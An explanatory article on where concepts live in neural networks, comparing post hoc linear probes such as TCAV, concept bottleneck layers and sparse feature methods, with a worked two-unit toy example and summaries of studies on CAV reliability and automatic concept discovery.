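# Where Concepts Live in a Model: Post Hoc Probes, Embedded Concept Layers and Sparse Feature Spaces Compared

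## What does it mean for a concept to be somewhere in a model?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "zebra", through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear rule, such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights are learned from training data rather than set by hand, so the numbers passed between layers come without labels. Researchers in concept-based interpretability try to supply these labels by looking for numbers, or combinations of numbers, that correspond to properties people have words for, such as "striped", "wooden" or "bearded".

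Researchers have looked for concepts in three ways. Some fit a small classifier to a layer of a trained model and see whether it picks out striped things. Others train a layer from the start so that its units stand for named concepts. Others rewrite a layer's numbers as a sum of a few entries from a very long list, then find out what the entries respond to. People tend to describe success with all three methods in the same words ("the model has a concept of stripes in this layer"), but the words can mean quite different things depending on the method.

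### Layers, directions and linear classifiers

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. If a layer has two units, every input becomes a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point. With a thousand units, the point sits in a space of a thousand dimensions, where the geometry works the same way. A direction in this activation space is an arrow, and moving along it changes several units at once in fixed proportions. The dot product of a point and an arrow of length one, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the point lies along the arrow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single input lies more or less far along thousands of directions at the same time.

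A linear classifier multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. On the sheet of paper, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a straight line, and the weights form an arrow at right angles to it. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a layer without changing the layer.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe an interpretation as a function from a space with axes for pixel values and activations to a space with axes for human concepts. They acknowledge that such a function may fail on some inputs and will never cover every concept people have. They define a concept by a set of examples, and in some of their experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI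 from the Inside*, use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no words for. Most research keeps to concepts that people can name and recognise, which makes it possible to check whether a method has found the right one.

### A layer with two units

A toy example that can be checked by hand helps with nearly everything that follows. Suppose an image classifier has a layer with two units. Stripes add (1, 0) to the activations and grass adds (0.6, 0.8), both vectors of length one. There are four images, all equally frequent. The classifier's zebra score adds 2 for stripes and 1 for grass, since zebras in photographs tend to stand on grass.

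The next layer has no access to "stripes" and "grass" as such, only to the two units. The weights that produce the right score are 2 for the first unit and −0.25 for the second:

| Image | Activations | Score from the concepts | Score from the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stripes only | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 2 |
| B, grass only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1 |
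| C, both | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 3 |
| D, neither | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Grass raises the zebra score by 1. It adds 0.6 to the first unit, whose weight of 2 turns that into 1.2, and the second unit then subtracts 0.2. But an analyst who went through the layer one unit at a time would probably conclude that grass counts against a zebra, because the second unit responds only to grass and has a negative weight.

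### Units with several meanings

The first unit in the example responds to stripes (with 1) and to grass (with 0.6). Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an invented but typical example from a language model, a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing the unit's value must also affect the model's behaviour for each of the unrelated concepts.

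Some neurons have one clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where many neurons detect curves and little else. It also reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

Part of the explanation is that the units may be the wrong axes. Many layers apply their non-linear rule to each unit separately, so training has some tendency to align concepts with units. The residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such rule. It is a running total to which every layer adds its output. One could rotate all the activations in the stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have exactly the same model with completely different units. Elhage and colleagues conclude that asking what a single unit in the stream means makes little sense.

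Earlier work on image models also suggested that concepts are represented as directions. A method called network dissection compares the region of a picture where a filter (a unit that scans the image) is active with the region that people have marked as, say, "head", and counts the filter as a head detector if the two overlap enough. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews a follow-up showing that a weighted combination of filters, which is a direction, represents a concept better than any one filter does.

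### The linear representation hypothesis

This leads to the assumption under most of the methods: a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the activations for an input are the sum of the directions present, each multiplied by its strength. In the toy layer this holds by construction:

activations = stripes × (1, 0) + grass × (0.6, 0.8)

Only this last step needs to be linear. Getting from pixels to "there are stripes here" can take any amount of non-linear computation. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect this arrangement: a later layer needs only one weighted sum to read a concept stored along a direction, but would need several steps to decode a more complicated representation.

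But calling a representation "linear" can mean several things. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims: that a simple probe can read the concept, that adding the concept's direction to the activations changes the output accordingly, and that the activations are a sum of such directions. One of these can be true while another is false. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

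The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the counterexamples: the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store the position of a word in concentric shells. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that the hypothesis never covered that feature.

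Evidence for linearity depends heavily on the exact feature tested. In an experiment in the same survey, researchers trained a model on move records from the board game Othello and then fitted linear probes for the state of the board. Probes for "black" and "white" discs reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. The test data also matter. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of one set of analogy puzzles of the king-and-queen type but under 30 per cent of a larger set. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error one is willing to tolerate. A claim such as "striped is linear in this layer, on these images, to within this error" can be tested. The hypothesis holds up poorly as a general law but fairly well as an approximation for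 many nameable concepts.

### Superposition

The two arrows in the toy layer overlap. Their dot product is 0.6, where arrows at right angles would give 0, so image B, which has no stripes, still lies 0.6 of the way along the stripes direction. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Both concept values can still be recovered here, because two units and two concepts give two equations with two unknowns. Grass is the second unit divided by 0.8, and stripes is the first unit minus 0.75 times the second.

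A third concept, water, adds (0, 1). A picture with faint stripes (strength 0.6) and some water (strength 0.8) then has activations (0.6, 0.8), identical to those of image B, so no formula can recover all three strengths in every case. This is called superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues give an exact test: there is superposition if the matrix of dot products between all pairs of directions has no inverse. For stripes and grass alone, the determinant is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the inverse exists and the layer has overlap without superposition. Adding water makes the determinant zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the layer has superposition.

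Training can produce this ambiguity because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. If faint stripes and water hardly ever occur together, reading (0.6, 0.8) as grass is nearly always right. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the two-unit case suggests. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

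Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

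This shows that superposition can happen, but whether it explains the polysemantic units of large models is still open. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature. The toy layer is another example, since its first unit has two meanings even though two units are enough for two concepts.

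### Three senses of "in the layer"

The claim that the concept "striped" is in the toy layer may mean that one can read the concept from the layer's activations. In this sense the claim is true. The first unit exceeds 0.8 only for images A and C, so a linear classifier with that threshold makes no mistakes.

It may instead mean that the model uses the concept. Testing this requires an intervention, in which one changes the concept in the activations and runs the rest of the model. Removing the stripes from image C means subtracting (1, 0), which leaves (0.6, 0.8) and lowers the zebra score from 3 to 1, so the model uses stripes. But if the same layer fed a different output, a "meadow" score equal to 1.25 times the second unit, removing the stripes would change nothing, even though the activations and the accuracy of the stripes classifier would be the same as before. Lee, Canby and colleagues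 call these two claims the formation and the use of a representation, and complain that the literature often conflates them. Barez and colleagues note that even a successful intervention, such as finding one direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, does not show that this direction is the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

In the last sense, which is the hardest to pin down, a concept is one of the parts into which the model's own computation divides. Such a part may be a direction and need not be a single neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) imagines a layer with one neuron for every pair of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly, because it only has to add up the red neurons, but in Olah's view the layer's features are the pairs and it has no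 "red" feature.

The same doubt applies to stripes and grass. Image C's activations are exactly the sum of A's and B's, so two concepts that add together can account for all four images. Three separate patterns, "stripes alone", "grass alone" and "both together", can also account for them, with at most one pattern active at a time. Both descriptions reconstruct every activation without error. We know which one is right in the toy case because we stipulated it, but we have no such stipulation for a real network. There is also no agreed definition of a feature that would settle the question. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

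### Three placements

The three places where researchers look for concepts differ on four practical points.

| | Post hoc probe | Embedded concept layer | Sparse feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the concepts? | The analyst, by collecting examples | The designer, usually by labelling training data | Nobody in advance; people name the features they find |
| When? | After the model is finished | Before or during its training | After both the model and the list of features are finished |
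| Does the model change? | No | Yes | No; a second, small network works on its activations |
| Must the answer pass through the concepts? | No | Yes in a bottleneck; only in part if some axes have no name | No, unless someone feeds the rebuilt activations back in |

The standard examples are TCAV, the probe-based method of Kim and colleagues; the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts first and computes its answer from them; and the sparse autoencoder, which learns the long list of features. A post hoc method works on a finished model without altering it, and for many users that decides which method to choose. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) advises choosing a method mainly by whether it is post hoc and whether labelled examples of the concepts exist.

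Some methods don't fit neatly into the table's columns. Some post hoc methods need no examples from the analyst and instead group similar pieces of images into candidate concepts. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, distinguishes these mined concepts from predefined ones. Some newer bottlenecks take their list of concepts from a language model, so no person labels anything.

Each approach also uses a different meaning of "in the layer". A probe by itself shows only that the concept can be read from the layer. A bottleneck makes the answer depend on units named after concepts, but it gives no information about concepts its designer left off the list. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the model's own features, with no guarantee that any of them will correspond to "striped". Barez and colleagues think bottlenecks suit cases where people already know which concepts matter. They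 lean towards discovery methods for safety work, where the main worry is failures that nobody has thought to name.

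## How does a linear probe find a concept in a finished model?

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) adds a second step to the linear probe. It measures whether the model's output would increase if the activations moved slightly in the direction the probe found. Kim and colleagues designed it for people who know little about machine learning. It works on any concept that a person can illustrate with examples, even if the concept wasn't in the model's training labels.

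### From example images to a direction

To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the sets apart. In an image network, a layer's activations form a grid with a list of numbers for each position in the picture, which TCAV flattens into one vector. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

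Many boundaries can separate the same two sets, so the choice of classifier matters. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original software uses a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the sets. In the two-unit toy layer, the images with stripes are A at (1, 0) and C at (1.6, 0.8), and those without are B at (0.6, 0.8) and D at (0, 0). The widest-margin boundary runs midway between the line through A and C and the line through B and D, so the CAV for stripes is (0.8, −0.6).

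### From a direction to a score

The next step needs the gradient of the class score, a list with one number per unit that gives how fast the score rises as that unit's activation goes up. (The class score is the raw number that the model computes for "zebra" before it turns its scores into probabilities.) The dot product of the gradient and the CAV is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

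sensitivity = gradient of the zebra score · CAV

The toy zebra score is 2 times the first unit minus 0.25 times the second, so the gradient is (2, −0.25) for every image. The sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 0.8 − 0.25 × (−0.6) = 1.75, which is positive, so a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. Saliency maps, a popular way to explain image models, use similar derivatives with respect to pixels to mark the parts of one picture where small changes affect the score most.

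The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. Scores between 0 and 1 occur because the non-linear steps after the layer make the gradient differ from image to image. In the toy model, only a weighted sum follows the layer, so every image has the same gradient and a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues skip such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability* (2024).

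The score also ignores the size of the sensitivity. Stripes add 2 to the toy zebra score and grass adds 1, but a correct CAV for either would get a TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could include magnitudes. A high TCAV score means that a concept shifts the class score in the same direction on most images, but the concept may not be important.

### Repeated runs

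Any two sets of images yield a concept activation vector (CAV), even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time, and run a t-test on the resulting scores. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among all the CAVs that passed, "striped" was the most important texture.

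Nicolson and colleagues use a variant with 30 runs per concept. They compare the scores with a baseline measured from CAVs trained to separate one random set from another, instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5. The measured baseline is usually very close to 0.5.

Both tests catch accidents in the random images but not in the concept images, which in practice stay the same from run to run. If all the striped photographs happen to show animals, all 500 CAVs will be partly CAVs for animals, and the scores will still be consistent.

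Tests with TCAV showed that "red" was relevant to the class "fire engine" and "striped" to "zebra", as expected, but also that "female" was highly relevant to "apron" in networks trained without gender labels. However, a CAV trained on photographs of women may also capture whatever else those photographs have in common. One quick check is to sort other pictures by how closely they match the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that suits and ties were part of the direction.

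### Relative CAVs and accuracy by layer

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random images, and call the result a relative CAV. With three textures (striped, dotted and meshed), the negative set for "striped" is the dotted and meshed images.

Many of their published scores are of this kind and need to be read differently. In the toy layer, the relative CAV for stripes against grass points from B to A, along (0.4, −0.8). Moving from B to A raises the zebra score by 1, which is the 2 for stripes minus the 1 for grass. If the direction is reversed, "grass rather than stripes" gets a TCAV score of 0, even though grass raises the zebra score.

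The classifier's accuracy on held-out images can be measured without computing a derivative, and Schwalbe describes it as the general stand-in for how well a layer encodes a concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect at every layer they tested, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers. Accuracy gives a lower bound on how well a layer encodes the concept, since a non-linear classifier might find the concept where a linear one fails. As the "meadow" score showed, even perfect accuracy does not show whether the model uses the concept.

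### Captions and eye scans

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the name of the object on each. They trained four networks on this data, each with a different amount of caption noise. At 30 per cent noise, for example, a random word replaced the right caption in 30 per cent of the pictures. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions, where one that had relied on captions would do badly.

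They then computed one CAV for the picture, using ordinary images of the class, and one for the caption, using captioned images with all pixels outside the caption shuffled. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture and had a high TCAV score for it. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions relied more on the picture and had correspondingly higher TCAV scores for it.

Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at saliency maps for the networks with no noise and with 100 per cent noise, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is a poor result for saliency maps, but the participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study does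 not compare the two methods directly. The direct evidence for TCAV is the match between its scores and the caption-free accuracy, which covers two classes and two very different concepts.

The medical example is closer to how people would want to use the method. A model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the most severe). At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors look for at that level and low for an unrelated sign. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm typical of level 2 also scored fairly high, which doesn't match doctors' rules.

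The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which is consistent with the score. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. Her conclusion seems reasonable, but the grading errors were the only independent evidence of the rule the model was following. A score may conflict with a doctor's judgment because the model is faulty or because the CAV is.

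### How the score for grass moves from 0 to 1

A CAV can easily be faulty. In the toy layer, the second unit's value is 0.8 for the images with grass (B and C) and 0 for those without (A and D). The widest-margin boundary is therefore a horizontal line at 0.4, and the CAV for grass is (0, 1).

A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the images without grass, (0.5, 0), from those of the images with grass, (1.1, 0.8). The difference, (0.6, 0.8), is exactly what grass adds to the activations.

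| | Widest-margin classifier | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| CAV for grass | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sensitivity of the zebra score | 2 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.25 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| TCAV score | 0 | 1 |

In every photograph, grass appears to lower the zebra score with the first CAV and raise it with the second. The second result is correct because grass adds 1 to the score.

The classifier correctly relies on the second unit, because it has to detect grass whether or not there are stripes, and stripes don't affect that unit. But using the arrow (0, 1) to change an image adds grass and removes stripes, because the arrow equals 1.25 times the grass direction minus 0.75 times the stripes direction. A step along it gains 1.25 from the extra grass and loses 1.5 from the missing stripes, for a net change of −0.25. TCAV keeps only the minus sign, so its score is as far from the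 truth as possible. More runs wouldn't help, because every run would produce much the same arrow.

### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that this is a general problem with classifier weights. They use "distractor" for anything in the activations unrelated to the concept, including other concepts. Training adjusts the weights partly to respond to the concept and partly to cancel distractors, and the cancelling can turn the weight vector away from the concept's direction.

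Even changing the scale of one unit can make a probe's weights point in a different direction from the concept's true direction. Multiplying a unit's activations by 1,000 makes the true direction's component in that unit 1,000 times larger, but makes the unit's weight in an unpenalised logistic classifier 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling all the units to a common range beforehand helps, but people often skip this step.

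Their remedy turns the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the units. Pahde and colleagues predict each unit from the label and use the resulting slopes as the CAV:

pattern-based CAV = covariance of activations and label ÷ variance of label

For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels out distractors that are equally common in both sets of images, such as the stripes in the grass calculation.

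To test this on real networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they knew. They stamped a date on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each class. Subtracting the activations for a picture without the concept from those for the same picture with it gives the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, in all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine, but the support vector machine was better at identifying which pictures contained the concept.

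The birds also allowed a test of TCAV itself. A network can only recognise each class by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested, while CAVs from classifiers fell short of that on two. This measure ignores the direction of the effect, so the wrong score of 0 for grass in the toy layer would also have counted as a perfect result.

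A more practical test was to retrain networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV for the stamped date, so that they would stop using the date as a shortcut. On pictures that all had the date added, the accuracy of one network (ResNet18) rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 59 per cent with the CAV from a support vector machine. Removing the shortcut more thoroughly seems to have reduced accuracy on clean pictures, which fell from 84 to 76 per cent with the pattern-based CAV and to 82 per cent with the other.

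The difference of means can mix correlated concepts together. Suppose that in the toy example every image with grass also has stripes (image C) and every image without grass has no stripes (image D). The difference of means is then (1.6, 0.8), and a step along it raises the zebra score by 3, of which 2 come from stripes. A classifier trained on the same images would find the same direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and they still recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept.

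### Disagreeing layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues examine what else can make a CAV misleading. Many of their tests use Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images that each contain four shapes in various colours and textures. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so it is clear which concepts should matter.

Nicolson and colleagues first examine the choice of layer. Ideally, a concept activation vector (CAV) in one layer would have the same effect on the model as a CAV for the same concept in a later layer. A non-linear step between the layers generally prevents this. For example, if the step sets negative values to zero, adding 1 to a unit at 1 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to a unit at −0.5 raises it by only 0.5. No single vector in the later layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every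 input requires the step to be linear, except for an added component that repeats each time the input shifts by the CAV. They think a trained network is unlikely to meet this condition.

TCAV requires only the signs to agree, so the proof doesn't imply that scores will contradict each other, though some do. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although probes for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate at both. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested but seemed to have no influence at earlier layers.

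Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (unanimous) and found averages of 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. Most scores were consistent across layers, but 23 per cent of the values for Elements and 14 per cent for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer cannot detect this disagreement.

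Another problem, which the researchers call entanglement, is that a CAV may represent more than its label. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset: one in which colour and shape were independent, one in which only triangles could be red, and one in which all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version, until they were nearly identical. The CAV for "red" also pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly encoded "not blue" and "not green". The designers of concept whitening, a way of training a layer so that its axes match concepts, had already discussed how correlated concept vectors can be.

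In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class defined only by texture and shape. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour and that the score is misleading.

The score may still be accurate. Every red shape in this version is a triangle, so a network could use red as valid evidence for a triangle without error. To find out whether it does, one would have to change the colour and see whether the score changes.

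CAVs can also depend on position. Because TCAV flattens the whole grid of activations into a vector, one can reshape a CAV back into the grid and compute its length at each position. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV was long on the left and close to zero on the right. An analyst who wanted a CAV for stripes in general would instead have one for stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues also used this dependence to show that a network treated the two sides differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for left-hand stripes scored high, while those for right-hand stripes often couldn't be told apart from random ones.

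They then applied this to a melanoma classifier, following an earlier study that used CAVs for skin cancer. With random images as the negative set, probes for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images in which experts had marked the concept as absent raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. But concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, now often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they shared a negative set.

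Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores looked plausible. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular structures counted towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers advise analysts to compute CAVs at several layers, compare the CAVs of related concepts, and map each CAV's length across the image.

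People can also manipulate TCAV scores on purpose, as Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

### Steadier and faster scores

Recent work has focused on noise and compute. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who runs TCAV twice on the same model and concept and gets scores of 0.7 and 0.5, only because the random images differ. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirm this on images, text, tables and mixed data. Using four times as many random images therefore halves the typical error.

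The TCAV score may not converge in the same way. In the toy layer, the "meadow" score is 1.25 times the second unit, and the true direction for stripes is (1, 0), so the true sensitivity is zero. An estimated CAV will be slightly off. If it is (1, 0.01), the sensitivity is 0.0125 and the TCAV score is 1; if it is (1, −0.01), the TCAV score is 0. More data shrinks the error of 0.01, but the error is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the TCAV score is still equally likely to be 1 or 0.

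Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no vote of each image with a graded one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α × sensitivity)

Here Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. α sets the steepness of the curve, and a very large α brings back the original score. With α = 1, the two meadow results become 0.505 and 0.495, close to neutral, as they should be. The two grass results become 0.40 and 0.84. These are closer together than 0 and 1 but still on opposite sides of neutral, so a graded vote does not correct a CAV that points the wrong way.

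Researchers usually reduce noise by dividing the examples into batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau find that the variance of this average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that, with a fixed number of examples, more batches mean smaller batches and noisier CAVs. Under a Gaussian model of the noise, they show that a single CAV trained on all the examples, with a suitable α, gives the same average score with no more variance. Another choice of α turns the vote into the probability that the concept has a positive influence. Their objection matters most when examples are scarce, but random images are usually plentiful.

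To save computing time, *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the support vector machine with a subtraction, the average activations of the concept images minus the average of all the images together. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46 times, and for one large network, RegNetY, the support vector machine did not finish within the time limit. The resulting vector is always shorter than the difference of means but points the same way, so it also gives the direction that Pahde and colleagues recommend for measuring sensitivity.

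Computing the derivatives is then the step that takes the most computation. *E-TCAV* (2026) approximates the scores from the penultimate layer, relying on agreement between layers. If only a weighted sum follows that layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV can again score only 0 or 1.

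## How are concepts found by grouping pieces of images?

A linear probe can only test concepts that someone has thought to collect examples of. An analyst studying a basketball classifier will probably collect pictures of balls and hoops, and will learn nothing about anything else the classifier relies on. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), cuts images of a class into pieces and groups those that the network represents similarly. People only have to name the groups.

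### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 classes of Inception-V3, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, using 50 photographs per class. They used a fast segmentation program to divide each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture objects, parts of objects and textures, giving 7,250 pieces per class. They resized each piece to the network's input size, padded it with grey, and recorded its activations at one late layer.

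ACE then groups the pieces with k-means clustering. The algorithm places 25 centres in the activation space, assigns each piece to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its pieces. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs, such as many pieces of the same lawn. It uses the pieces in each remaining cluster as the concept images for a TCAV score, and ranks the concepts by that score.

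ACE keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces and discards at least 86 per cent. This makes the clusters tidier, but the explanation then covers only a small part of the network's input.

### Tests with people and with the network

Thirty people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time for concepts found by ACE and 97 per cent for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. In another test, they chose four pieces from one cluster over four random pieces from the same class 96 per cent of the time. They also described the cluster in one word, and on average 56 per cent of them used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

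The intruder score is near-perfect partly because ACE trims each cluster to its most typical members. The one-word answers are probably a better measure of how clear the concepts are.

To test how important the concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues cut up 1,000 new photographs, matched each piece to a concept, and added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Adding just the top five concepts recovered about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

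They also pasted pieces from a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. The network could recognise a zebra, for example, from pieces of its skin without seeing its shape. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40 per cent correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

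The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48 of them. ACE was designed to find concepts like this, since few analysts would have thought to collect pictures of jerseys. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats.

### Fragments, single labels and clusters

A resized patch of asphalt surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the network's training data, so its activations may not match those that asphalt produces in a whole photograph. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) raises this problem and a deeper one, which is that the segmentation program draws its boundaries without using information from the network, so ACE explains regions of images rather than concepts inside the model. Replacing TCAV with another importance score, as one later method does, solves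 neither problem.

K-means also gives every piece exactly one concept. Suppose the four images of the toy layer are pieces of photographs, showing stripes (A), grass (B), both (C) and neither (D). With four clusters, "both" becomes its own concept, unrelated to stripes or grass. With three, the best grouping merges stripes with grass, because A and B are the closest pair.

A coherent cluster also doesn't have to be a part of the model's computation. ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these as different things or the clustering split one concept into three. The jumbled images show that the network responds to the pieces, but it would respond to them in either case.

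### Is the set of concepts complete?

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain very little of a model's behaviour. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore score the whole set. They measure how strongly each concept is present in each part of an input, train a small network to turn these values back into activations, and run the rest of the original model on the result:

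completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means the concepts carry enough information to match the model's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

One example is a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept appears independently in half of the inputs, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the output, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair has 1. TCAV can miss both concepts because adding either one raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so the signs cancel out to a score of about 0.5.

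Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using ConceptSHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. A concept's score is the average rise in completeness when it joins each possible subset of the other concepts, with weights that depend on the subset's size. In the example, each concept gets 0.5.

They also search for concepts that maximise completeness, with a penalty that keeps the concepts distinct and close to real pieces of the input. They tested this on generated images with up to 15 shapes, only 5 of which determined the labels, so the correct concepts were known. People who looked at the examples for each discovered concept identified all 5 shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.75 with plain k-means and 3 with ACE.

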